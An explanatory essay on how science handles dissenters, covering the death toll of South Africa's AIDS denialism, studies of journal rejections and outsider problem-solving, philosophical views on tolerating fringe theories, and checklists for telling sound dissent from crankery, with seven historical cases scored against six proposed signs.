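Utah's legislature set aside about $5 million for cold fusion within weeks of the announcement. The state's National Cold Fusion Institute opened in August 1989, after several laboratories had already failed to repeat the experiment, and closed in June 1991. The United States authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation in June, after many patients had taken a drug that did not help them.

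The worst harm was in South Africa. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki called AZT toxic and said the government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS and appointed Duesberg and other dissenters to an advisory panel. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that HIV is the cause, according to *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker*, but the government continued to obstruct treatment.

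*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) estimated the harm done by the country's policy by comparing how many people received the drugs with how many could reasonably have been treated. In 2005, about 320,000 people died of AIDS. South Africa was treating 23% of those who needed the drugs and could have treated 50%, so the study attributed 27% of the deaths, or 86,400, to the policy. For 2000 to 2005, it attributed about 334,000 deaths to the policy, along with 35,000 babies born with HIV. The estimate of deaths depends on how fast treatment could have expanded, and ranges from 227,000 to 503,000 under other assumptions. The 50% figure was cautious, since neighbouring Botswana reached 85%.

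AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* describes a separate estimate by Nicoli Nattrass, who put the number of preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007 at 343,000. Her comparison was the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy.

These are estimates of the harm the policy did, and nobody knows how much of it was due to Duesberg. Mbeki had turned against AZT before he appointed the panel, and *Social Studies of Science and denialism* suggests that his supposed anti-colonial agenda may have mattered more. But Duesberg and the other scientists on the panel gave the policy a respectability it would otherwise have lacked.

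Acting on a dissenter's advice can be reasonable, and even doctors who doubted Semmelweis had good reason to try chlorine. But Mbeki's government held back drugs that had already worked in randomised trials. One was nevirapine, which the manufacturer had offered to supply free for five years. In a trial, a single dose each for mother and baby nearly halved HIV infections compared with a short course of AZT.

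## Does science shut out newcomers, and would it gain by hearing more of them?

Thabo Mbeki's government listened to dissenters who were wrong. Scientists can make the opposite mistake and turn away people who are right. That mistake is harder to count, because a good idea that nobody publishes leaves little trace. Researchers have measured part of it by following papers after journals rejected them, comparing research fields before and after a leading scientist died, and looking at who solves problems that company laboratories could not. The results suggest that science misses good work from newcomers, but nearly all the newcomers in these studies were trained scientists.

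### What three medical journals turned away

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), 757 of the 946 rejected papers later appeared in other journals. The researchers then counted how often other scientists cited each paper.

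On average the journals chose well, since the papers they accepted collected more citations than the ones they rejected. This is weak evidence, because being published in *The Lancet* itself brings a paper more readers. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes a better comparison, among 89 papers that reviewers had scored and the journals had then rejected. The papers with higher scores later earned more citations, though the link was weak. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology journals, compares papers published in the same journal, so the journal's prestige cannot explain the difference. Papers that another journal had previously rejected earned only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

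The medical journals did much worse with the 14 most cited papers, all of which they had rejected. Bloom (2014) notes in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that editors had turned down 12 of the 14 without sending them to reviewers. Siler's team suggested that gatekeeping, the decisions of editors, reviewers and funders about which work to publish or pay for, has a problem with exceptional or unconventional research.

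The three journals did no better than chance at spotting the biggest successes, but their record shows no sign of prejudice against such papers. They accepted 62 of the 819 papers that eventually appeared somewhere. Editors who picked 62 at random would have accepted only about one of the top 14, and about a third of the time they would have missed all 14, as the journals did. The journals did accept the 15th.

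Bloom, the executive editor of the BMJ, replies that its editors do not try to predict citations. They look for research that could affect how doctors treat patients and that will interest a broad readership, so rejecting a paper that later becomes famous is not always a mistake. She also distinguishes the job of reviewers, who check whether the work is sound, from that of editors, who decide whether it suits the journal. Rejected authors tend to confuse the two. When an editor rejects a dissenter's paper without sending it to reviewers, the journal has not judged whether its claim is true. Clancy points out that every highly cited paper in the sample found a journal within 500 days, so rejection did not silence these authors.

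Grant reviewers have a similar record. In 2009 the US government gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, extra money to fund projects it would normally have turned down. Clancy reports that 4% of these projects produced a paper that ranked in the top 5% for citations, compared with 7% of the projects that reviewers had rated highly enough for normal funding. The reviewers were right about which group was better, but the projects they would have left out included plenty of good ones.

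The best evidence on whose papers get past journal editors comes from a study of more than 110,000 papers submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. The University of Vermont reports that editors at *Science* rejected about 80% of submissions without review. The two journals accepted 11.6% of papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% from the least prestigious. The researchers could not compare the quality of the papers, so they do not claim that prestige caused the difference. They also found that authors from elite institutions were rejected more often once their papers reached reviewers. That could mean that editors had given these authors the benefit of the doubt. Sam Zhang, who led the study, wants journals to test this by hiding authors' names.

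### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Studies of scientific revolutions have found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept the new theory. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested Planck's idea on ordinary research instead.

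They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. Using software that matches articles by subject, they defined 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers and, for comparison, 31,142 around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. One of the scientists who died was Ira Herskowitz, who studied yeast in San Francisco. They built one subfield around his 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores. One of the subfields they compared it with was built around a paper on hepatitis C, which appeared in the same journal that year and had a senior author at a similar stage of his career.

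After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Much of the extra work was influential. Among people who had never worked with the star, the number of papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but brought in ideas from elsewhere, and the extra papers cited no earlier work from the subfield. But these newcomers did not overturn the subfield's accepted views, so they were not dissenters like Wegener. Azoulay and colleagues measured how far new papers displaced earlier ones and found no radical break.

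The reason newcomers had stayed away is less clear. The stars had seldom been in a position to block them, since only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels in their last five years and another three edited journals. The influx was larger after the death of a more eminent scientist, so Azoulay and colleagues think newcomers had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The star's former co-authors may also have helped keep newcomers out. Where several of them sat on grant panels, there was no sign of an influx, although that estimate is very uncertain. These comparisons are only correlations, unlike the main result.

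The study covers only the life sciences, where most researchers work in small specialised groups. It also counts what each subfield gained but not what others lost. A scientist who moves into yeast genetics has less time for something else, so science as a whole may have gained less than 8.6%.

### Problems that company laboratories could not solve

The claim that people solve problems better when their own field is further from the problem's goes back to a study of InnoCentive, a website where companies posted research problems. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) analysed 166 of these problems, 49 of which the companies declared solved. More than 12,000 scientists opened the detailed descriptions, but only 993 people submitted a solution.

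The finding about distance rests on a much smaller group, the 320 people who completed a survey, including 39 winners. They rated how far the problem lay outside their expertise on a scale from 1 to 7, and each extra point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. But the researchers could no longer confidently distinguish this result from chance when they left out people who had worked in teams. People also rated the distance after they knew whether they had won, which may have influenced their answers.

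Women were more likely to win than men, and Jeppesen and Lakhani think this is because scientific institutions have kept women at the margins. But only seven of the 39 winners in the survey were women, so the finding needs repeating with a larger group.

The companies' own specialists had already failed to solve most of these problems, so the field's usual methods had been tried, which left more room for methods from elsewhere. In one case, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what the company had thought was a chemical engineering problem. On a new problem in chemical engineering, a chemical engineer would probably still have a better chance than an outsider.

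Most attempts failed even here. The problems attracted about ten submissions each, roughly 1,640 in all, and 75 of those, under 5%, won a prize. The winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 hours for the others. Almost three-quarters of the winners had adapted something that they or somebody else had already developed.

### Newcomers with doctorates

Of the InnoCentive solvers who answered the survey, 65% had a PhD and another 19% had another advanced degree. Azoulay and colleagues could identify newcomers only if they worked at an American medical school or held an NIH grant, so their results could not include amateurs. Both studies are about experts from other fields, hardly any of whom were challenging a consensus. The studies are good reasons to make it easier for a physicist to work on a chemist's problem, but they provide almost no evidence about amateurs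 who dispute settled results, such as a retired merchant with a new value of pi.

Citations are also a poor measure of truth. Scientists cite a paper because they use its method, because everybody else cites it, or because they think it is wrong. The happiness ratio had hundreds of citations before Nick Brown and his co-authors debunked it. The studies of journals and of dead scientists therefore measure how much attention the work received. InnoCentive's standard was better in this respect, because a company judged each solution against requirements it had set in advance, without knowing who had sent it.

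### Michael Polanyi's defence of orthodoxy

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who later became a philosopher, defended scientific authority even though he had good reason to resent it. During the First World War he worked out a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules collect on a solid surface. He thought the surface attracts molecules from far enough away to hold several layers of them. The American chemist Irving Langmuir thought very short-range forces hold a single layer, and most chemists came to agree with him.

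Polanyi moved to Germany and defended his theory in front of Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber. They were not persuaded, because the forces the theory required did not fit what physicists then knew about electricity in atoms. In 1930 he and the physicist Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to show that such forces could exist. Chemists still took decades to accept the theory, which they now use for porous materials such as charcoal.

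In 1963 Polanyi looked back on the affair and concluded that it could not have been avoided. He argued that scientists need a shared view of how nature works and must presume that evidence against it is mistaken, even when they cannot say what is wrong with it. Otherwise they would spend their time chasing errors. He knew that this sometimes suppresses a good idea. In its summary of his views, Mars Hill Audio says that scientific authority is still necessary and that "the risk of mistakes has to be taken".

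Polanyi opposed directing research from above. In *The Republic of Science*, he compares scientists to people doing a jigsaw puzzle together, who each watch what the others have done and choose the next piece for themselves. Putting one person in charge would limit the group to what that person could think of. Polanyi wanted scientists to choose their own problems freely, but he expected their colleagues to judge the results strictly.

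The argument shows that a field needs a filter, but not how strict it should be. It was also easier for Polanyi to be generous because he had made his name with other research. A young chemist with nothing but the rejected theory might have left science, and would not have been invited to write about it 50 years later.

### Why a field should spread its bets

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its work between a likely theory and an unlikely one. A scientist who wants to work on the true theory should choose the likelier one. But if they all do, nobody is working on the alternative when the favourite turns out to be wrong.

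Suppose ten teams are looking for the cause of a disease. Theory A has a 90% chance of being right, and theory B has the other 10%. Each team working on the right theory has an independent 50% chance of proving it, and a team working on the wrong theory will prove nothing.

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that someone finds the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 89.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 94.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 98.0% |
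| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

The tenth team adds almost nothing to theory A, because nine others are already working on it, but it would add nearly five percentage points by switching to theory B. The best split is seven teams on A and three on B, though all ten, including those three, should still believe that B is probably wrong.

In this example, the tenth team does more good by switching to theory B only if B has more than about a one in 500 chance of being right. If the chance were one in 1,000, the team would do slightly more good by staying with A. Continental drift in the 1920s was well above the break-even point on any reasonable estimate, while most of the ideas people sent to the US Navy were probably below it.

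Kitcher also pointed out that ambition can help spread scientists across competing theories. If the teams on the winning theory share the credit equally and ten teams work on A, each can expect about 9% of the credit. A team working alone on B can expect only 5%, so nobody switches. With 20 teams on A, the expected share falls to 4.5%, and B becomes the better choice for someone who wants to be famous. A crowded field may therefore pursue both theories without any help, but in a small field a funder may have to pay someone to work on the unlikely one.

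Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, used computer models to show how sensible scientists can drop a good idea too soon. In these models, each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far and learns from colleagues' results. Suppose a standard treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows the second figure. If the new treatment is first tried on ten patients, there is about a 17% chance that four or fewer will be cured, which would make it look worse than the standard one. If every doctor hears about that trial and goes back to the standard treatment, nobody will collect the results that could correct the mistake. If four groups each try the new treatment on ten patients before hearing from the others, the chance that all four get such a bad result is less than one in 1,000.

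Zollman's historical example was Palmer's failure to find stomach bacteria in 1954, which discouraged others from looking. Some people who were stubborn, or who had not heard about Palmer's result, might have found the bacteria sooner. But stubbornness helps only if it is temporary, because people who never change their minds will not agree on the truth, however good the evidence gets. Later work with similar models found that limiting communication helps mainly when the question is hard and data are scarce, and that scientists do better on easier questions by sharing everything.

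### Should scientists study fringe theories?

Gradowski goes further than Kitcher or Zollman and asks scientists to be more open to even the wildest fringe theories, including those from members of the public. Scientists can reject a theory and still tolerate it, which means at least not interfering with research on it. Gradowski would also like them to work out the most charitable version of a theory before judging it.

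The main evidence for this view is a list of theories that scientists once ridiculed and now accept. In 1859 a naturalist proposed that birds find their way by sensing the Earth's magnetic field. Twenty years later the biologist August Weismann dismissed the idea in *Nature* as absurd. In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Fritz Merkel used electric coils to change the direction of the magnetic field around robins, and the birds changed direction to match. Sailors also made 235 reports of seas that glowed to the horizon between 1915 and 1993, but scientists did not confirm the phenomenon until 2005, using old satellite images.

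The delay in accepting that birds have a magnetic sense came partly from ridicule and partly from careful judgment of the evidence available. Researchers had looked for a magnetic sense several times, for example by attaching magnets to pigeons, and had failed to find one. In the 1950s they also discovered that birds steer by the Sun and stars, so a magnetic sense no longer seemed necessary.

The list is also open to survivorship bias, because it contains only successes. Gradowski accepts that most fringe theories have failed so far, but replies that we cannot infer much from this when scientists refuse to work on them. That is a fair point about untested theories, but it does not apply to cold fusion, which laboratories around the world tried within weeks, or to Pauling's vitamin C treatment, which the Mayo Clinic tested twice. Both got the kind of attention Gradowski recommends, and neither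 worked as its champions had said.

Critics also worry about the resources that tolerating fringe research would take. Gradowski answers that fringe researchers usually pay for their own work, and that scientists already spend time and journal pages on shaming them. This is convincing for the minimal kind of tolerance, which takes no resources. It would also help if scientists stopped punishing colleagues who take an interest in a fringe theory, since Gradowski says that anyone who does so openly risks their career.

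Charitable study takes experts' time. *Science* and *Science Advances* together received more than 50,000 submissions in 2025, and since 2026 some archives and conferences have limited how many papers each person may submit. Reading bad ideas also made the US Naval Consulting Board's examiners negative about inventions in general. Gradowski doubts that anyone can yet weigh the benefits and drawbacks of tolerance in general, but thinks it might be possible for a particular theory. Starting with particular theories seems right, because the resources needed for a test and the value of a success vary so much between them.

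### When dissent does harm

In 2015 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried to specify when dissent holds science back. They were thinking mainly of climate change. They argued that dissent from an accepted claim is harmful when four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks the field's accepted standards.
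- The research is arranged to avoid false alarms that would cost producers money, at the price of missing real dangers to the public.
- The producers and the public are mostly different people.

This kind of dissent forces scientists to keep answering needless objections, and it can frighten them into stating their findings more weakly than the evidence allows.

These conditions separate some cases well. James Smith's value of pi fails the first, because ignoring or believing him would have done little harm. The aerosol scientists who said COVID-19 was airborne were disputing a claim with severe consequences, but their research met normal standards. A company that pays for shoddy studies to show its product is safe meets all four.

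Duesberg's case fits Biddle and Leuschner's conditions less well. His denial that HIV causes AIDS did enormous harm, but he was not protecting a producer, and the company that made AZT stood to lose if people believed him. The conditions are meant to be sufficient for dissent to be harmful, so they can miss other kinds of harm. The second condition can also be hard to apply, because the establishment usually sets a field's standards. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann have argued that attempts to single out bad dissent are unreliable and could catch good dissent too.

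Duesberg's claim did harm when people acted on it. Scientific American's *Dissent in Science Is Essential*, an opinion piece by the neuroscience student Matthew Nolan, gives the example of Christine Maggiore, a campaigner with HIV who rejected the standard drugs, even when she was pregnant. She and her three-year-old daughter died of infections linked to AIDS. Nolan complains that some dissenters rely on their right to disagree instead of on evidence. Scientists could test Duesberg's claim without anyone stopping treatment, as the comparison of haemophiliacs showed.

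### Paying for a test of an idea that is probably wrong

How confident people should be in an idea before acting on it depends on what they plan to do. Someone who works on it alone, at their own expense and without endangering others, doesn't need anyone's permission, but replacing a treatment that works requires strong evidence that the new idea is right.

A test falls between the two. Suppose one costs $200,000 and the idea would be worth $100 million if it worked. The test is worth paying for if the idea has more than a 0.2% chance of working. At 1% the test is a bargain, even though the idea is still 99% likely to be wrong. The dissenter therefore cannot cite the grant as evidence that the idea is right.

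## Which signs separate sound dissent from crankery at the time?

A funder who can pay for one test has to choose among many ideas before anyone knows which are right. Scientists who get theories from strangers have the same problem, and several have written down the warning signs they use, some about the author's behaviour and others about the argument or the evidence.

### Signs about the person

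Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002) quotes a description of the typical crank from a 1952 book by Martin Gardner, an American writer on mathematics and science. The crank's most important trait, according to Gardner, is that he works in almost total isolation from his colleagues. He also tends towards paranoia, believing that he is a genius and that his colleagues are blockheads who persecute him. He attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, often in jargon he has invented. Gardner distinguished crank ideas from a middle group of working hypotheses that lacked data. He put the expanding universe in this group, and astronomers have since accepted it.

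Rejection can cause some of these traits, so they also appear in people who are right. Semmelweis called one of his critics a murderer, and a dissenter whom journals and conferences turn away will look isolated.

*The Crackpot Index*, published by the mathematical physicist John Baez in 1998, turned such traits into a points system. Authors start with minus 5 points. They get 1 point for each statement that is widely agreed to be false, 5 for each word in capital letters, 20 for suggesting that they deserve a Nobel Prize and 40 for comparing themselves to Galileo. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without any concrete testable predictions. That penalty is about the theory, but most of the others are about how the author presents it. An otherwise faultless paper scores 15 if it makes twenty false statements and 35 if its author claims to be a new Galileo.

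*The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, by Caldwell, adapts the system to claims about prime numbers. His version, which he calls partly a joke, also counts some evidence in the author's favour, subtracting 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area.

### Signs in the argument

In *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist* (2007), the physicist Sean Carroll says that people who want scientists to examine their discoveries should first learn the basics of the field, as hundreds of graduate students do every year. They should also deal openly with the main objections and explain the discovery completely enough for others to use it.

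Carroll's example of dealing with objections is a paper claiming that dark matter, the unseen material astronomers infer from its gravity, is unnecessary. If the claim seems to conflict with a standard method of calculation, a cosmologist looks in the introduction for a paragraph that admits this and explains why the method does not apply, and throws the paper away if there isn't one. Carroll has also argued with people who offered to explain any experimental result with their theory once he told them the result, but nobody else can use such a theory to predict anything.

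Carroll's list covers how to earn a hearing, but someone can meet its criteria and still be wrong. Duesberg, for example, was wrong despite knowing far more about retroviruses than most of his critics.

*Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), addresses the narrower question of how to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Aaronson looked only at the text, because judging papers by their authors' names risks elitism. His first sign is that the authors did not use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics. He estimates that this flags at least 60% of wrong claims, but it would also have flagged David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing.

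Aaronson's better signs concern the reasoning. One is that the argument proves too much. For example, an argument that computers need an enormous time to solve a hard problem might apply equally to a similar problem that they solve quickly. Another is that the paper conflicts with a known impossibility result and never mentions it, as angle trisectors' papers do. The sign he often finds decisive is that the methods seem too weak for the problem, though this is also the hardest to apply. He compares it to a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for twenty minutes and says you are in Beijing. You can see Chinese signs, but you are probably in Chinatown, because the drive was too short to reach Beijing.

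Readers can disagree about whether a paper shows these signs. One commenter objected that a celebrated and correct proof of a fast way to check whether a number is prime failed three of the ten tests. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in it when he first read it. He also warns that a paper can fail some of his tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong.

### Signs in the evidence

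Capable scientists can fool themselves too. Langmuir (1968), in *Pathological Science*, the transcript of a talk from 1953, describes several who did. (Langmuir was the chemist whose theory of adsorption had beaten Michael Polanyi's.)

In 1929 Bergen Davis of Columbia University reported that alpha particles, which are fast-moving helium nuclei, captured electrons travelling beside them at certain exact speeds. A change of a hundredth of a volt in the voltage driving the electrons supposedly made the effect vanish. His colleague Barnes measured it by counting faint flashes on a screen in the dark. Langmuir visited the laboratory and whispered to the assistant at the controls to change the voltage without telling Barnes. After that, Barnes's counts bore no relation to the voltage. Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube. Langmuir thought Barnes was perfectly honest but always had an excuse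 ready. In a short 1931 article, Davis and Barnes admitted that they could not reproduce the effect.

The French physicist René Blondlot made a similar mistake in 1903. He believed that a brick left in the sun gave off "N-rays" that made a faintly lit piece of paper easier to see, but ten bricks worked no better than one. During a demonstration, the American physicist R. W. Wood secretly pocketed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays, and Blondlot got the same measurements as before.

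Langmuir listed six symptoms that such cases share:

- A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause does not increase it.
- The effect is close to the limit of what anyone can detect, or shows up only after many measurements.
- The researchers claim great accuracy.
- They propose fantastic theories that go against experience.
- They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
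- The ratio of supporters to critics rises to about 50%, then gradually falls to nothing.

In *Pathological Science*, a web page for physics students, Smoot names cold fusion as a modern case. It fits Langmuir's symptoms well, with its unknown nuclear process and excuses about palladium. But Wegener's theory had some of the symptoms too, because the Greenland measurements were near the limit of detection and many geologists found the theory fantastic. The symptoms are a good reason to run a blind test, in which the observer does not know what result to expect, but they cannot replace one.

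### Why no single rule works

Philosophers have long looked for a rule that separates science from pseudoscience, a task they call the demarcation problem. The best-known rule is Karl Popper's, that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could show it to be false. Gordin (2021), in *On the Fringe*, explains that Popper admired Einstein for predicting how much the Sun would bend starlight, because measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have proved him wrong. Popper thought the followers of Marx and Freud, by contrast, could explain whatever happened.

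Gordin gives two reasons why Popper's rule fails. First, a failed test does not show what went wrong. If a theory predicts a reading of 32.8 and the instrument shows 5.63, the instrument may be faulty. When schoolchildren botch an experiment, their results don't refute physics. Second, the rule sorts theories badly. It does not suit geology or evolutionary biology, which reconstruct the past from many clues, and it accepts as scientific anyone who can name an observation that would change their mind. Gordin quotes the philosopher Larry Laudan, who pointed out in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983) that flat-Earthers, astrologers and circle squarers could all pass. Creationists also quote Popper to argue that theirs is the scientific side.

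Many dissenters make claims that are testable and false. James Smith's value of pi, for example, is extremely easy to refute. Laudan wanted philosophers to give up the word "pseudoscience" but still separate reliable knowledge from unreliable. It is more useful to ask whether a dissenter's claims are reliable than whether they are pseudoscience.

Mainstream research can also fail Popper's test. In string theory, which many leading physicists have worked on, particles are tiny vibrating strings in a universe with extra dimensions. Chaudhuri (2016), in *On Science, pseudoscience and String theory*, concludes that it is not science, partly because detecting those dimensions would take an accelerator nearly a million billion times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider. Duff (2011), in *String and M-theory*, defends the theory. He admits that it cannot yet make a decisive prediction, but argues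 that quick confirmation by experiment is a poor guide to which physical theories eventually succeed. The lack of predictions might add 50 points to string theorists' score on Baez's index. It is a good reason not to be confident that the theory is true, but it does not make them cranks, since they know the existing physics thoroughly and publish their calculations for others to check.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* reports that most people who work on the question now agree that Popper's rule does not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) notes much more agreement on particular cases than on general criteria. Some recent philosophers therefore combine several criteria, an approach Bárdos and Tuboly survey.

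### Watching how a theory changes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought people should judge a theory by how it develops. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) describes a research programme as a core of central claims, protected by extra assumptions that its supporters can change when something goes wrong. Every programme has results it cannot explain, so having some does not discredit it. A programme is progressive if it leads to the discovery of new facts, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts they already know. *Science as Successful Prediction* defines new facts as ones that the older theory makes improbable or even forbids.

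When a planet strayed from its expected path, Newton's followers could suppose that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculate where to look. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia instead, they explained why the prediction had failed, but Lakatos says their explanations never led to a surprising prediction that came true.

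Whether a change to a theory leads to new findings helps to distinguish a reasonable repair from an excuse. Bretz's switch from a volcano to Lake Missoula as the source of the floodwater was a repair, since it was later supported by Pardee's giant ripples, which a slowly draining lake would not have left. Fleischmann and Pons's complaint about palladium led to no new findings.

Lakatos warned that his method does not offer "instant rationality". He thought critics should be lenient with new programmes, which may take decades to succeed, and that it is not dishonest to keep working on a degenerating one. This leniency is fair to Wegener, who died more than thirty years before the best evidence for moving continents arrived. But Lakatos set no deadline, so supporters of cold fusion could use his argument to justify continuing their work indefinitely.

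### Six signs to look for

Together these ideas suggest six signs that people can look for while a dispute is still open:

1. Mastery of the existing case: the dissenter can state the specialists' best evidence and answer it.
2. New data or a new instrument, which other people can check.
3. A risky and specific prediction, meaning one that would probably fail if the dissenter were wrong.
4. Revision after failure: the dissenter drops or changes a claim when the evidence goes against it.
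5. Growing support among specialists who have examined the evidence.
6. A credible account of why the field missed it.

New data matter because a dissenter who has them doesn't have to argue that many trained people misread the old data. A dissenter with a better instrument only has to argue that those people could not see what it shows.

A prediction should also follow from the claim it is meant to support. Scorzato (2016) invents a Professor Furbetto, whose theory of gravity matches Einstein's except that the strength of gravity changes over time, with no detectable effect until disaster strikes on 31 December 2017. By adding assumptions, Furbetto also predicts three winning lottery numbers. Scorzato replies that it is simpler to assume constant gravity and the three numbers separately, because the theory of gravity does not produce the numbers by itself. A prediction can also come true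 by luck. If 1,000 people each make a prediction with a one in 1,000 chance of coming true, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be right.

Support for a dissenter counts as evidence only if it comes from people who could have concluded that the dissenter was wrong. Applause at a conference for opponents of relativity is not evidence against relativity, even if some of the audience have physics degrees.

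In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests judging whether a whole field could have missed something by asking what its experts would gain by being right. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit from it, so obvious mistakes in share prices seldom last. But the governors of the Bank of Japan earned no more if Japan's economy grew, so Yudkowsky thought it reasonable to side with economists who said the bank was creating too little money. In his view, a mistake can last because the people in charge gain nothing by fixing it, because they can't tell whose information to trust, or because nobody can fix it alone.

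Dissenters can easily invent explanations for why a field has gone wrong. Every field has grants, reputations and fashions to blame, whether or not it is wrong. Bretz could complain that geologists were prejudiced against sudden catastrophes, but so could Velikovsky, who attacked the same preference for slow processes in a 1955 book. An explanation is more credible if a sceptic can check it without first accepting the dissenter's claim. For example, anyone could confirm from the old papers that Palmer had not used a silver stain when he failed to find stomach bacteria.

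### Scoring seven cases

The scores below use what people could have known at the date given. That date is before specialists had settled the question or, for Duesberg and Velikovsky, while supporters still disputed it. "Yes" is worth 1 and "partly" ½. A prediction gets "yes" only if it had already come true, and "partly" if it was vague or still untested.

| Case | Mastery | New data | Prediction | Revision | Support | Account | Total |
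|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener, 1926 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | 3 of 6 |
| Marshall, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No failure yet | Yes | Yes | 4½ of 5 |
| Semmelweis, 1850 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | 4½ of 6 |
| Bretz, 1928 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | 3½ of 6 |
| Duesberg, 1993 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | 1 of 6 |
| Velikovsky, 1962 | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | ½ of 6 |
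| Cold fusion, end of 1989 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | 1½ of 6 |

Several of these scores are debatable. Wegener gets "no" for new data because he relied mostly on other people's publications, although nobody had assembled that evidence so thoroughly. Semmelweis widened his theory when a patient with cancer turned out to be a source of infection, but he later defined childbed fever in a way that made the theory almost impossible to refute. Fleischmann and Pons get "partly" for their account because physicists had little reason to try their kind of experiment.

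All four people who were right score higher than the three cases that were wrong, but this ranking depends on when they are scored. In April 1989, while Georgia Tech was still reporting neutrons, cold fusion would have scored 3 out of 5, with "yes" for new data and "partly" for everything else except revision, which nobody could judge yet. In January 1927, before Bretz gave up his volcanic explanation, he would have scored 2½, so a comparison at those early stages would have favored cold fusion.

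A dissenter's willingness to revise a claim is the best sign for telling the cases apart, but it can be seen only after something has gone wrong. Mastery of the field is among the least helpful signs, because Duesberg had more of it than Wegener. It is more useful for ruling out amateurs such as James Smith than for judging between trained scientists.

The signs would also have missed John Lykoudis, the Greek doctor who was right that an infection causes ulcers. He had no bacteria to show, no proper records and hardly any support among specialists. Jacques Benveniste, who was wrong about extreme dilutions, would have looked much better before the blind test because he was an expert with new data and a paper in *Nature*.

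### Choosing the signs in hindsight

A sign can fit all seven cases and still fail on others, because such signs are easy to find once the outcomes are known. For example, the four people who proved right were 41 or younger when they first made their claims, while Duesberg, Velikovsky, Fleischmann and Pons were all 45 or older. This age pattern fails once the list includes Marshall's partner Robin Warren, who was right in his mid-forties, and Nick Brown, who was right at about fifty.

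A meaningless sign with an even chance of appearing in each case has a 1 in 128 chance of appearing in all four right cases and none of the three wrong ones. Among 100 independent signs of this kind, there is a 54% chance that at least one will look perfect. The six signs have better reasons behind them than youth does, but the table cannot show that they work, because they were chosen partly from knowledge of these cases.

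Nobody has validated the six signs on a random sample of dissenters. A test would take a random sample of claims from, say, the unorthodox papers that journals received in 1960. People who did not know how the claims turned out would score them, and somebody else would compare the scores with the outcomes. Without such a test, the likelihood ratios are unknown and the totals in the table are not probabilities. The signs also overlap, since specialists are more likely to support someone who has new data.

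### When cranks learn the list

Cranks can learn to imitate the signs of sound dissent. Anyone can stop writing in capital letters, leave out comparisons to Galileo and use TeX. Suppose that half of right claims, but only 5% of wrong ones, come with a careful answer to the standard objections. That sign has a likelihood ratio of ten. If half of wrong claims come to include such an answer, the ratio falls to one and the sign is useless. Scorzato gives his imaginary professor good manners, a wide education and many friends with PhDs for much the same reason.

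Some people who try to pass will really study the field, and a few may discover their mistake, as many visitors to the US Naval Consulting Board did.

A successful prediction that independent groups have checked deserves more weight than any amount of careful writing, because it is harder to fake. A crank can write a fluent summary of geology, but has no control over whether the sea floor has matching magnetic stripes or whether a sceptical laboratory finds bacteria. However, such confirmation often comes late.

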